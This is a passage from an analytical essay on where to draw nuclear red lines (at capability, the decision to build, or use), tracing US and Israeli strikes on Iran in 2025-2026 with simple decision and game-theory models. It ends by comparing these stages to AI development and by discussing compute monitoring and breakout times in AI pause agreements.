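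During the same months, the Trump administration changed its demand while negotiating with Iran. On April 14 Trump's envoy, Steve Witkoff, suggested that Iran could keep enriching uranium to 3.67 percent, as under the 2015 deal. The next day he said Iran had to eliminate enrichment. By May 18 he was calling enrichment the "one very, very clear red line" and ruling out even 1 percent of an enrichment capability. Trump had also set a 60-day deadline for an agreement.

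Israel attacked on June 13, the day after that deadline by Trump's count and two days before the next scheduled round of talks. Netanyahu justified the attack partly by Iran's capability, saying it had enough highly enriched uranium for nine bombs. He also pointed to signs of a decision to build a weapon, saying that in recent months Iran had taken unprecedented steps "to weaponize this enriched uranium." His third reason was not nuclear: Iran planned to build thousands more ballistic missiles.

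Four days later a reporter reminded Trump of Gabbard's testimony. "I don't care what she said," he replied, in the exchange that Brewer cites. "I think they were very close to having them." On June 20 he said she was wrong. That day Gabbard wrote that Iran could produce a weapon within weeks to months if it decided to finish assembling one. This was consistent with her testimony in March that nobody had ordered a weapon, because she was now describing how fast Iran could act on such an order. Trump treated Iran's being close to a weapon as an answer to whether it was building one.

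### Which layer the strikes enforced

On June 22 American bombers hit the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz, and missiles struck the nuclear complex at Isfahan. The strikes seem to have enforced a line on capability. Witkoff had named enrichment as the red line a month earlier, Iran had refused to give it up, and the deadline had passed. In his address that night, Trump said the objective had been "the destruction of Iran's nuclear enrichment capacity." A television interviewer asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio whether the United States had seen intelligence that Khamenei had ordered a weapon. Rubio called the question irrelevant because, he said, Iran had everything it needed to build one.

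The other reading is that the strikes enforced a line on the decision to build a weapon, and came before there was proof of that decision because waiting for it was too dangerous. The Israeli campaign fits this reading better. Israel killed scientists whom it accused of working on weaponization, and it would have had less reason to do so if it had cared only about centrifuges. Iran's computer modeling in 2024 also resembled work that the 2015 deal banned outright, so this reading doesn't depend on proving that Khamenei had given an order.

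Brewer suggests that the difference may hardly have mattered to people making decisions at the time. Once a country can make the material in a week or two and its engineers are studying designs, remaining doubt about its intentions can seem "like a distinction without a difference."

That describes the pressure on them well, but the difference still mattered to Iran. If the line was at the decision to build, Khamenei had not clearly crossed it and could have stayed safe by stopping the weapons research. If it was at enrichment, Iran had been across it for nearly twenty years and could become safe only by dismantling its plants. Brewer credits Israel with intelligence good enough to catch a rush for the bomb in time. That weakens the argument that waiting was too dangerous, because a government with such intelligence has less need to attack before the rush begins.

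The evidence suggests that the United States enforced a line on capability, while Israel acted on both capability and weapon lines and took advantage of Iran's loss of air defenses. The American threat afterward was also about capability. When a reporter asked Trump on June 27 whether he would bomb Iran again if it could enrich uranium to a level that concerned him, he said he would, "without question."

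By that standard the strikes were incomplete. They badly damaged the enrichment plants, but Brewer notes that the 60 percent uranium survived in tunnels too deep for American bombs. *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons?* (Zimmt, 2026) reports that in the following months Iran worked to restore some enrichment capability at Fordow and sped up construction at Pickaxe Mountain, a deeply buried site. Iran also still had at least several hundred advanced centrifuges. But Ynet's *Trump changes course on Iran as Israeli intelligence warns* reports that Western agencies found no sign after the strikes that Iran was enriching to a high level or taking other steps toward a warhead.

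### The war of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026, on a much larger scale, and killed Khamenei in the opening strikes. This attack is hard to match to any one layer. Fortune (2026) reported that Trump and his senior officials gave different justifications, including setting back a nuclear weapons program and preempting a ballistic missile attack. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said regime change was not the aim. Brewer thinks it was, and connects the timing to Iran's weakness, mass protests early in the year, and fears that Iran was rebuilding its military.

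An attack on the government goes well beyond enforcing a nuclear red line. A state can give up centrifuges or stop research to end a punishment, but no nuclear concession would satisfy an enemy that wants to overthrow its government. Iran responded with much less restraint than in 2025, striking American bases and energy facilities in the Gulf and taking control of the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet for much of the region's oil.

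Iran's clerics chose Khamenei's son Mojtaba to succeed him. American officials knew little about whether he would order Iran to build a bomb, according to a March story carried by ArcaMax.

The two sides stopped fighting on April 8. On June 18 the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on ending the war. In it Iran reaffirmed that it would "not acquire or develop nuclear weapons," which is close to the formula of 2012. The memorandum left enrichment and the uranium stock to further talks, with a deadline of 60 days.

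The talks never got that far. Fighting resumed in July, and each side accused the other of breaking the agreement. In an article excerpted in Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News 7/28/26* (2026), Ariel Levite wrote that the memorandum was "dead for all intents and purposes." The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that by early August Iran was stepping up attacks on American bases and allies.

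### What American intelligence said about the new leader

On July 24, news sites differed in how they reported a new American assessment of Mojtaba Khamenei. The headline of Ynet's *Iran's Mojtaba Khamenei pursuing nuclear warhead, US intelligence says* (2026) suggested that work on a weapon was under way. Gulf News' *Iran's new leader Mojtaba Khamenei seen as more hawkish on nuclear arms* (2026) described him only as more willing than his father to build one. Only Ynet's version would put Iran across a red line on the decision to build.

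Both versions come from one New York Times article by Julian Barnes. Its headline, as listed by the Carnegie Endowment, described the new leader as "more open to pursuing" a nuclear weapon. The Right Scoop's *US intel believes Iran's new supreme leader wants nukes far more* (2026), a post on a partisan blog that disputes the article's slant, quotes a long extract. In it, officials briefed on the assessments say that Khamenei is far more interested than his father in pursuing a weapon and that his government has "ambitions to develop advanced nuclear weaponry." They also insist that Iran has made no move to restart its nuclear program. Iran had moved some centrifuges to Pickaxe Mountain, which some officials saw as an attempt to protect them.

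The warhead in Ynet's headline refers to the kind of weapon he would prefer. According to Ynet's summary, he sees less value than others did in a crude bomb that would be hard to put on a missile, and wants a warhead that Iran could eventually make small enough for a long-range missile. This preference is about a future weapon, and it could mean a longer wait, since a missile warhead takes more work than a crude device.

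The officials added that most of the intelligence about his views came from before the war, so the assessment is limited as evidence of the war's effects. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's leadership increasingly interested in development of nuclear weapons* reported that the agencies believed the killing of the elder Khamenei had intensified Iran's nuclear ambitions. The extract raises only the possibility that the war made Iran more likely to pursue a weapon. If the son already wanted one in 2025, the attack put him in charge without changing his mind.

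Barnes pointed out that the finding could give Trump a further reason to escalate. If it did, the trigger would have moved again, from what Iran could do or had ordered to what its leader was thought to want.

### Back to enrichment

In September, the seventh month of the war, Trump still said the war was about a weapon. He told a memorial event that Iran had been "very close to obtaining it," according to Al-Monitor's *Could Iran's nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026). He had also repeatedly threatened to strike Pickaxe Mountain, where the known danger was centrifuges and construction.

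American demands in the negotiations were about capability. The administration insisted on no enrichment in Iran at all. In an article that the Carnegie Endowment excerpted in July, Logan Mintz and Matthew Sharp found this hard to reconcile with the administration's apparent tolerance for enrichment elsewhere as it promoted nuclear exports. The American ambassador to the UN said that a new nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia envisioned no enrichment, but the possibility of Saudi enrichment had already become part of the argument about Iran.

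In November the main obstacle in the talks was the uranium Iran had already enriched, and Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026) reported that they had stalled over it. The secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council repeated that the uranium would not leave the country, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. Higashi (2026), in *An Iran-US deal is still possible*, described the United States as wanting everything in "one big shot": an open strait, the return of inspectors, and the dilution and disposal of the highly enriched uranium. Iran wanted to proceed in steps, as the June memorandum had.

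Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026) reported that on December 5 Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said talks could resume if the United States showed it was serious. A naval commander said the same day that the strait remained closed and only five or six ships were passing through each day, compared with more than 3,600 a month before the war.

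### Whether enforcement brings on the decision

Critics of the war argue that attacking a country for being able to build a bomb can persuade it to build one. Rosemary Kelanic, of a think tank skeptical of American military intervention, said in July that Iran now had a much greater incentive to get a weapon, to deter further attempts to bring down its government (Defense Priorities, *Iran's new leader is more open to pursuing a nuclear weapon*, 2026). She said this made the war counterproductive by its own stated aim.

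Zimmt, a researcher at Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, has collected much of the Iranian evidence. In October 2024, before any strike on the enrichment plants, 39 of the 290 members of parliament signed a letter calling for a change in defense doctrine, which Brewer reads as code for nuclear weapons. In September 2025, three months after the strikes, 71 members openly called for nuclear weapons. After the 2026 attack, Mostafa Najafi, a commentator close to the Revolutionary Guards, argued that staying at the threshold attracts attacks and that only a weapon deters them. Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, a member of parliament, said that Iran had already suffered the consequences of building a bomb and might as well finish one.

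Such statements show that the argument is popular, but members of parliament don't make the decision. Some speakers may also be misrepresenting the past. Ali Shamkhani, an adviser to the elder Khamenei, said in October 2025 that if he could return to the 1990s, when he became defense minister, he would support building a bomb. According to the seized archive, Iran was already planning five warheads around that time.

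Other Iranians drew the opposite lesson from the strikes. Mohammad-Reza Naqdi, a senior adviser in the Revolutionary Guards, listed ten attacks on nuclear-armed states. Zimmt rightly answers that most such attacks did not threaten the state's survival, which is what Iran's leaders most want to protect. Others doubted that Iran could build a force large enough to matter. Ariabarzan Mohammadi, a professor in Tehran, thought deterrence would take at least thirty bombs and ten test explosions, at least half of them using warheads fired on missiles. The commentator Davud Heshmati noted that Iran couldn't hide its tests and had no submarines or other forces that would survive a first strike.

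The risk of being caught while building a bomb may matter most to Iran's leaders. Abdolrasool Divsallar, a researcher at a UN disarmament institute, argued in September 2025 that a country needs enough conventional strength to buy time while it assembles its first bomb. Iran lacked that strength and faced an enemy prepared to strike quickly, so he thought a change of doctrine unlikely. The strikes therefore gave Iran's leaders more reason to want a bomb but also made it more dangerous to start building one.

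The 2026 war also gave Iran an alternative to nuclear weapons in the Strait of Hormuz. Mohsen Rezaei, a former Revolutionary Guards commander who now advises the supreme leader, said the strait was worth more than "dozens of atomic bombs." In 1987 he had told Iran's leaders that they would need nuclear weapons, among other things, to win the war with Iraq. Zimmt warns that some of these reassuring statements may be meant to hide a secret program, but thinks at least part of the debate is genuine and still unresolved.

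Earlier attacks on nuclear reactors had mixed results. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein began a larger, secret weapons effort, which the historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer attributes largely to the attack. Syria is not known to have built another reactor after Israel bombed its reactor in 2007. Iraq had money and a growing number of scientists, while Syria had depended on North Korea for help. Iran is much more like Iraq in this respect, and has far more nuclear material and expertise than Iraq had in 1981.

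An attack that makes Iran's leaders more likely to order a bomb could still make them less likely to get one, if it reduces the chance of success enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that before an attack there is a 10 percent chance that they will order a bomb and an 80 percent chance that the attempt would succeed. The overall chance of a bomb is 8 percent. If the attack raises the chance of an order to 30 percent but cuts the chance of success to 20 percent, the overall chance falls to 6 percent. If the chance of success falls only to 40 percent, the overall chance rises to 12 percent. The surviving uranium matters so much to the argument because it makes an attempt more likely to succeed. The strikes gave Iran's leaders new reasons to order a bomb but left them most of the material for one, and inspectors have not been watching that material since June 2025.

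The prediction that Iran would decide to build a weapon has not visibly come true yet. More than a year after the first strikes, American officials saw no restart of the program. The Jerusalem Post reported that some assessments put the setback at perhaps only six months if Iran had begun repairs and enrichment at once. Iran apparently passed up that chance to recover quickly. This is weak evidence of restraint, since Iran could also be waiting for the bombing to end, and outsiders have been slow to learn of its decisions before.

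Iran's weapons research in 2024 suggests that pressure can also move a country toward a bomb without any formal decision to build one. Critics of enforcing red lines fear this kind of effect, though Israel was not enforcing a nuclear red line then.

Zimmt advises convincing Iran's leaders that trying to build a bomb would put their own survival at risk. This would be a threat against the decision to build, and it needs the assurance that they will be safer if they hold back. The February attack makes that assurance hard to give, because the United States and Israel killed Iran's supreme leader although, as far as their own agencies had publicly reported, he had not ordered a bomb. In December Araghchi was still asking for conditions that would prevent further attacks on Iran, which an American demand limited to enrichment and uranium would not provide.

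## How the three layers compare on warning, false alarms and assurance

Iran's nuclear program advanced under most of the red lines that American officials drew, partly because of how they defined those lines. A rival that wants a weapon but not a war will look for ways to get closer to the weapon without clearly crossing a line.

Altman (2015), in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, describes the same behavior in territorial disputes. States have gained land far more often by fait accompli, taking it and leaving the opponent to accept the loss or fight, than by threatening the opponent into giving it up. Opponents draw red lines to deter such seizures, and challengers look for gray areas in those lines. Two-thirds of all land grabs since 1918 targeted a gray area on the map, such as an unclear border or an island between two countries.

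### Weak points in a line

Altman argues that four weaknesses make a line especially vulnerable. A line is arbitrary if nothing obvious separates one side of it from the other, and imprecise if the two governments can disagree about where it is. It is unverifiable if the enforcer can't tell whether the rival has crossed, and incomplete if the rival can reach the same goal by another route. All four have appeared in nuclear history.

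In 1984 President Reagan warned Pakistan's ruler, Zia ul-Haq, not to enrich uranium above 5 percent. Pakistan passed 5 percent within a few years, and American aid continued until 1990. The limit was arbitrary, since enriching to 6 percent is not very different from enriching to 5, and it is hard to break with an ally over so small a step. But a better line might also have failed, because the United States needed Zia's help to arm Afghan fighters against the Soviet Union.

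A ban on a whole type of plant is less arbitrary, because the difference between having none and having one is clear. In the 1970s the United States pressured South Korea into cancelling the purchase of a French reprocessing plant and Taiwan into dismantling its own reprocessing work. Both depended on American protection. France also pulled out of a contract to build a reprocessing plant in Pakistan, but the line on reprocessing did not cover enrichment, and Pakistan, which was already working on centrifuges, made its bomb from uranium instead.

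Red lines on a finished weapon can be imprecise. Israel promised not to be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East. In November 1968 a Pentagon official, Paul Warnke, asked the Israeli ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, what the word meant. Rabin suggested that a weapon Israel had neither tested nor announced wouldn't count as introduced, but Warnke thought that having one was enough.

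A nuclear test is a much clearer trigger, and Washington came to rely on it with both Israel and Pakistan. But a country can build bombs without testing them. Pakistan could assemble bombs for about a decade before it tested any, in 1998. South Africa called off its test in the Kalahari after the superpowers found the site, then built six bombs without testing any. It can also be hard to tell whether a test has taken place. In 1979 an American satellite recorded a double flash, the usual sign of a nuclear explosion, over the southern ocean, and experts still argue about what it was.

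Netanyahu's 2012 red line set a limit on Iran's stock of 20 percent uranium gas but not on its centrifuges. Iran kept the stock below that limit, partly by converting some of the gas to oxide for reactor fuel, and went on installing centrifuges that would let it enrich faster later. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) objected that the Obama administration, by singling out enrichment above 90 percent, gave the impression that it would tolerate designing, testing or even producing a warhead.

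These examples suggest that a line should be as exact as possible, but Noronha (2024), in *Blocking the Breakout*, prefers one that is firm but not overly precise. The paper was written for JINSA, an American group that favors close security ties with Israel. The argument for such a line is that a rival who knows exactly where the line is also knows how far it can safely go, while one who is unsure may keep its distance. Vagueness does less harm when the rival is far from a bomb. Brewer and Miller noted that for years American presidents could avoid thinking too concretely about what would trigger force, because Iran was many months or years from having the material, but that by 2021 they no longer could. Vague lines were also of little help to Iran in its 2024 crisis with Israel.

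Lebovic (2016) makes a more basic complaint in *Red Lines and Green Lights* that governments prefer things they can count. In the Cold War, Americans argued about Soviet missile numbers and treaty loopholes and paid too little attention to what the Soviets wanted. Lebovic thinks the early effort to stop an Iranian bomb repeated this mistake by concentrating on where to put the line. This is a fair criticism of numerical lines, but a government that acts on it has to rely on its judgment of the rival's goals, and such judgments about Iran were often uncertain.

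### Time left after a crossing

A line can prevent a weapon only if the enforcer has time to act after the rival crosses it. Let D be the delay before the enforcer notices the crossing, R the time it needs to respond effectively, and T the time the rival needs to get from the crossing to its first weapon. The line can work only if:

D + R < T

In the table below, the figures for time left come from Levite and Dalton's scale, using the short end of their range for a threshold state. The delays and response times are invented. All figures are in weeks.

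| What the rival does | Time left (T) | Detection delay (D) | Response time (R) | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens a first enrichment plant, which it declares | 104 | 4 | 52 | 48 |
| Reaches the threshold at declared plants | 13 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Orders a weapon from the threshold, and the enforcer has excellent sources | 13 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Orders a weapon from the threshold, and the enforcer has weak sources | 13 | 26 | 4 | −17 |
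| Orders assembly when it has already made the parts | 3 | 2 | 4 | −3 |
| Uses a weapon | 0 | Under 1 | 1 | Below zero |

A line on use can only deter, and it can never meet the condition because the rival already has the weapon. Whether a line on the decision to build meets it depends almost entirely on the enforcer's intelligence, and once the rival has made the parts, even excellent intelligence may come too late.

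Quick detection at declared plants depends on inspectors. Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy, commenting when Hassan Rouhani was Iran's president, expected the IAEA to detect and report a breakout attempt within days. It thought Iran was more likely to try a "sneakout" at a secret plant, where detection could take much longer. Inspectors have been absent since June 2025, so the estimate of days no longer applies even to Iran's declared plants.

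The best-documented delay in detecting a decision is the four years that American agencies took to learn of Iran's 2003 halt. A decision to stop probably leaves fewer traces than a decision to start, but even a tenth of that delay, about 21 weeks, would be too long for a rival that needs 13.

The response time depends on the kind of response. Iran accepted limits on its program in the interim agreement of November 2013, nearly seven years after the UN first imposed sanctions in December 2006. Sanctions this slow can stop a bomb only if the enforcer starts very early or the rival isn't rushing. A government that has planned its air strikes and moved its aircraft could act within days, but the strikes also have to work, and those of June 2025 left Iran with its uranium enriched to 60 percent.

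The time left can also shrink, because a state that realizes its enemies have found it out may hurry or settle for a cruder bomb. It also depends on the kind of weapon, since a government that fears a bomb in a shipping container has less time than one that fears a warhead on a missile.

If a government treats a rival's growing capability as a reason to plan strikes, position forces and agree on a response with its allies before the line is crossed, it will need less time to act on a later decision. But these preparations also make the rival less sure that restraint will keep it safe.

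### Counting wrongful and missed responses

An early line leaves more time but catches more states that would never have built a weapon. Suppose that 20 states can build a bomb and that two of them will do so unless somebody stops them. A government that enforces a capability line acts against all 20. With a line on the decision to build, its intelligence agencies have to find the two. Suppose that good agencies notice 90 percent of builders and wrongly accuse 5 percent of the other states, while weak agencies notice 30 percent and wrongly accuse 10 percent. If every response succeeds, the average results are:

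| Line | Builders stopped | Other states punished | Builders missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 2 | 18 | 0 |
| Decision, good agencies | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Decision, weak agencies | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Use | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Even the good agencies punish one innocent state for every two builders they stop, because innocent states far outnumber builders. The weak agencies punish three for every builder they stop.

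In the table, the earlier capability line stops 0.2 more builders than a decision line with good agencies, but it also punishes 17.1 more innocent states. If the punishment is bombing, that is about 86 needless attacks for each extra bomb prevented (17.1 ÷ 0.2). With weak agencies it is about 12 (16.2 ÷ 1.4). It's hard to imagine a government accepting the first ratio, and the second would be hard to accept even for people who think one more nuclear state is a disaster. Both ratios look much more reasonable if the punishment is stricter inspections or a ban on selling centrifuge parts, so an early line goes better with a mild response.

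These results depend heavily on how many of the 20 states would build a weapon. Levite and Dalton's list of states that explored nuclear weapons includes 13 that have held them at some point and 21 that never did. The 13 make up 38 percent of the list, equivalent to nearly 8 in 20. If 8 of the 20 would build, 92 percent of the good agencies' accusations are correct, compared with 67 percent if only two would. For the weak agencies, the figure rises from 25 to 67 percent. The agencies' skill is the same in both cases, and the figures rise only because more of the states would build.

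Iran's known history of weapons work is probably the best defense of singling it out. The bomb is fairly common among states with such a history, a group that excludes Japan, which has only civilian plants. But most states in that group still ended up without a bomb.

Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* studies nuclear programs that governments targeted, many of which were officially peaceful and under IAEA inspection. Some of these may have been false alarms, but a program's official description isn't enough to tell. The IAEA was inspecting Iraq's Osirak reactor when Israel bombed it, but Saddam Hussein wanted a nuclear weapon.

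The example assumes a fixed number of builders, but a red line is meant to change that number. An enforced line on enrichment might persuade several states never to start enriching, leaving fewer to punish. It could also convince states that already have enrichment plants that they need a bomb for protection. Which effect is larger depends on whether a state can make itself safe by complying.

### Whether the rival has a safe side

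A threat gives a state a reason to hold back only if holding back makes punishment less likely. Let d be the chance that it suffers the punishment if it builds a bomb, and f the chance that it suffers the same punishment if it doesn't. The extra risk it runs by building is:

d − f

This difference is 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85 with the good agencies and 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 with the weak ones. So false alarms harm innocent states and weaken the threat against guilty ones. If an enforcer is certain to attack any state with the capability, the difference for a state that has it is 1 − 1 = 0. That state will be bombed whether or not it builds a weapon, so the threat gives it no reason to stop at the threshold.

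Such a state could still try to get back across the line by destroying centrifuges while inspectors watch, if its leaders can bear the loss and the humiliation. But a line on knowledge, like the one Bush suggested in 2007, may leave it no safe position, because it can't destroy what its engineers know.

Giving up the equipment may not be enough either. Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, explains why a state may expect punishment even after it concedes. The enforcer often has other demands and can keep up the pressure over those. Other enemies may attack regardless of what the enforcer promises. A concession can reveal past misdeeds and invite new threats. Iran had all three worries, because Washington also objected to its missiles and allied militias, Israel could attack on its own, and an honest account of the old weapons work would have confirmed that Iran had lied about it.

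Pauly proposes a remedy for each problem. The enforcer can tie a particular penalty to a particular demand, so that a partial concession brings partial relief. It can show that it controls the allies who might spoil a settlement. It can also disclose to the target what it already knows, so that a confession reveals little more. The 2015 deal used the first remedy, lifting nuclear sanctions in return for nuclear limits while leaving American sanctions over missiles and terrorism in place. That assurance lasted until a new American president withdrew from the deal in 2018.

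American governments seem to find threats easier to make than assurances. By Pauly's count, the National Security Strategies published since 1987 contain, on average, thirteen times as many threats as coercive assurances. Other states also have reason to doubt American assurances because of what happened in Libya, which surrendered its nuclear program in 2003. Eight years later, NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its government. NATO was responding to the violence against the uprising, not to anything nuclear, but a leader deciding whether to give up a weapons program would notice what happened to Muammar Gaddafi.

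A rival can keep its plants and still comply with a red line on the decision to build, as long as it does not order a bomb, but it is hard for the rival to prove that nobody has given the order. If the line names activities such as casting uranium metal, and the rival lets inspectors into the workshops where it could do them, it can offer at least some evidence. A line on use requires the least, because the rival only has to leave its weapon in storage.

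### What models of preventive war add

Political scientists have used game theory to study the choice between attacking and waiting. In their models, one state may acquire a weapon that would shift the balance of power, and its enemy can attack now to prevent the shift. The results depend on what the enemy can see.

*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) models a rising state that chooses whether to invest in greater military power. If its enemy can see that choice perfectly, the threat of a preventive war deters the investment and there is peace. If the enemy can miss it, the state may be tempted to build in secret and present the result as a fait accompli. The enemy knows this, so it may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is building anything.

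A simplified version shows how that can be rational. Let q be the chance that a state has a secret program although nobody has found one, L the loss to its enemy if the program succeeds, C the cost of attacking, and e the chance that an attack would work. The enemy attacks if:

q × e × L > C

If the loss is 100, the cost is 30 and an attack is certain to work, the enemy attacks whenever q is above 30 percent. In the earlier example, the agencies found no sign of a weapons program. If they would have noticed a program 30 percent of the time, q is 41 percent and the enemy attacks, but in 59 percent of such cases the state had no program. If they would have noticed a program 90 percent of the time, q is about 9 percent and the enemy waits.

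If an attack would work only half the time, q has to be above 60 percent for attacking to be worthwhile, so the enemy waits in both cases. Better bombs can therefore cause more mistaken wars, because they make it worthwhile to attack on weaker suspicion.

In the full game, q isn't fixed, because the state is more tempted to build if it expects its enemy to wait than if it expects an attack. The simplified version also leaves out false evidence, which mattered a great deal in Iraq in 2003.

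A capability line should work best before the rival has built its plants, when it can still deter large, visible investments. A decision line covers the choice that is easiest to hide, so it carries more risk of a mistaken war. Once the rival has a working weapon, the shift in power has already happened, and only the weapon's use can still be deterred.

Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, start from a different assumption. Everybody knows that the rival, B, is trying to get the weapon, and the uncertainty is about when it will succeed. In each period it succeeds with probability λ. Its enemy, A, already has the weapon and would win a war with probability p₁₀ now, but only p₁₁ once B has it too. War costs the two sides c_A and c_B, measured as shares of what they are fighting over, and δ is how much they value the next period compared with this one. Rearranged, the condition for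 A to attack is:

[δ ÷ (1 − δ)] × λ × [(p₁₀ − p₁₁) − (c_A + c_B)] > 1 − p₁₀ + c_A

The left side grows with the chance that B succeeds and with the size of the shift in power. The right side is how much worse war is for A than the best offer B could make, which is to concede everything until it has the weapon. B can't credibly promise to keep conceding after that, so sometimes even this offer won't prevent a war.

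Suppose that A would win with probability 0.9 now and 0.5 later, that war costs each side 0.1, and that δ is 0.9. The condition becomes 9 × λ × 0.2 > 0.2, so A attacks if B's chance of success exceeds 11 percent per period. If the shift in power were no larger than the combined cost of war, A would not attack even if B were certain to succeed.

Those figures assume that λ stays constant. Bas and Coe also let it rise as the program progresses, which gives A a reason to put off a war and its losses until B seems close. By waiting, A risks that B gets lucky and finishes early. They think this helps explain why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union in the late 1940s. American leaders expected a Soviet bomb to take a long time, but the Soviets tested one in 1949. The model also explains why a state would hide its progress even if everyone knows about its program. A state that is progressing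 slowly may do better to let inspectors confirm its slow progress.

The assumption that B never stops trying fits the Soviet Union much better than it fits a threshold state. For a state like Iran, λ is roughly the chance that its leaders order a bomb times the chance that the engineers finish it. Suppose the engineers would succeed 80 percent of the time. If the chance of an order in a given period is 10 percent, λ is 8 percent and A waits. If the chance is 15 percent, λ is 12 percent and A attacks. A small change in analysts' estimate of the leaders' intentions can therefore determine whether A attacks, even if the state has installed no new centrifuges.

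*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe 2016) relaxes this assumption. In its model, one state can invest in a nuclear program, and the other sees its efforts and progress imperfectly over time. Unless they reach a deal, the watching state waits until a bomb seems imminent and then attacks. Because both progress and detection involve luck, the model produces bombs that come as a surprise, crises over suspected progress and sometimes mistaken wars. Bas and Coe report that the historical evidence fits the model, and that the progress of programs and intelligence about it explain most confrontations of this kind.

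If that is right, governments tend to act late, whatever red line they announced. But Israel bombed the Iraqi and Syrian reactors years before either was likely to yield a bomb, probably in part because bombing a running reactor could spread radioactive material. An attacker may be watching for its last good chance to strike, which can come long before the weapon is close. A plant deep inside a mountain also creates pressure to strike early.

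In the 2016 model, better monitoring, or measures that slow a program down, may encourage states to seek a bomb. This is probably because an enemy that can see the program clearly can safely wait, which makes starting one less dangerous. In separate work on nonproliferation deals, Bas and Coe find that agreements are most likely when a program is rudimentary or when it seems close to success. The late deal has to offer the state more, so a state that expects one will refuse the early deal and keep building. If a government draws a red line on capability, its rival may therefore hold out for better terms near the threshold, where a failed negotiation is much more likely to end in an attack.

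### The layers side by side

The better a government's intelligence, the stronger the case for drawing the line at the decision to build rather than at capability. A government can also use both lines. It can answer growing capability with inspections, sanctions and military planning, and reserve force for specified weaponization work. This spares states like Japan from attack, gives a threshold state a reason not to start that work, and lets the government respond faster if a rival does. The approach still fails if the rival can hide the work until it is finished.

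| | Latent capability | Decision to build | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observability | Good at declared plants, poor at secret ones | Poor for an order, somewhat better for named weaponization work | Usually good for the attack, sometimes poor for who carried it out |
| Time left to prevent a weapon | Years at a first plant, months at the threshold | Months from the threshold, weeks or less once the parts exist | None |
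| False alarms | Many, unless the enforcer also judges intent | Few with good intelligence, many with weak intelligence | Few about the attack, more about the attacker |
| Legality of crossing | Often lawful under the NPT if the state declares its material | Unlawful for NPT members once it amounts to "manufacture", which the treaty leaves undefined | Treaties forbid gas and germ attacks in war, and most governments condemn them |
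| Assurance | Weak for a state already across, unless it can dismantle and be believed | Clear in principle, but the state can't easily prove restraint | Clear, since the state can keep a weapon it doesn't use |

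## Whether AI has separate stages of capability, decision and use

A government can choose whether to draw a red line at capability, decision or use only if these stages are far enough apart for it to notice one before the next begins. Iran took twenty-one years to get a large centrifuge plant, and would have needed perhaps another year or two to build a missile warhead once ordered to do so. Artificial intelligence also develops in steps, but some are much shorter and harder to see.

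### From chips to a harmful act

Building an advanced AI model takes large numbers of specialized chips, data centers to house them and a great deal of electricity, which the industry collectively calls compute. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), an economic model of a pause in AI development, distinguishes between using compute to serve customers, to make models more capable and to make them safer. The same chips can do all three, so a data center is like a hall of centrifuges in that outsiders can see it is there but not what its owner is using it for.

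In a training run, the chips repeatedly adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well on its training data. The trained model is a large file of these weights. Developers usually train it further, for instance to make it better at writing code or to make it refuse dangerous requests. They also connect it to tools such as a web browser. A model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps is called an agent. A company's staff often use a new model before the public can. The company can then release the model by letting customers use it on the company's computers or by publishing the weights for anyone to copy.

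The times in this table are rough and vary a lot between developers.

| Stage | What an outsider could see | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centers | Buildings, power lines and large chip purchases | Months to years |
| Training run | Heavy electricity use, which serving customers also causes | Weeks to months |
| Trained model | Nothing, unless the developer reports it | Exists when the run ends |
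| Further training and tools | Very little | Hours to months |
| Internal use | Very little | Can start the same day |
| Release | The release itself | Often weeks or months of testing first |
| Harmful act | Often the damage, less often who caused it | Minutes to days |

Inspectors could watch the first two stages much as the IAEA watches enrichment. Gan describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, under which the United States and China would declare their compute, let inspectors count chips, and train models only in data centers that inspectors audit. The later stages are harder to watch because a model, unlike uranium, is a file that a developer can copy in minutes or hours. Modern War Institute's *An algorithmic loosening of the atomic screw* lists the difficulty of observing thresholds among the first limits of the nuclear comparison.

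### A counterpart to breakout time

Gan's model contains something close to a breakout time for AI. In the model, two countries agree to pause when one is six months behind the other. If the country that is behind secretly continued, it would need 12 months to catch up. Catching up takes longer than the original gap because 81 percent of that country's initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and it has less to learn from the leader as it gets closer. The real gap may be similar to the one in the model. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023.

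The catch-up time shrinks during the pause, because both countries keep installing chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speeds up with the square root of compute. After two years:

compute: 2⁴ = 16 times as much

research capacity: √16 = 4 times as much

A country that began cheating at that point would catch up in 5.74 months. Its extra chips would shorten the time it needed, just as Iran's growing stock of 60 percent uranium shortened the time Iran needed to build a bomb. In the condition D + R < T, the time left (T) halves, but the other country still needs just as long to notice and respond. In Gan's main example, the two countries can sustain the agreement for 18.9 months. After that, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth to them. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months.

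The inputs come from a scenario, so these figures are illustrations, not forecasts. The model also covers only capability. It estimates how soon a rival could match a level of capability, but not how long the rival would then need to do harm, just as breakout time leaves out weaponization.

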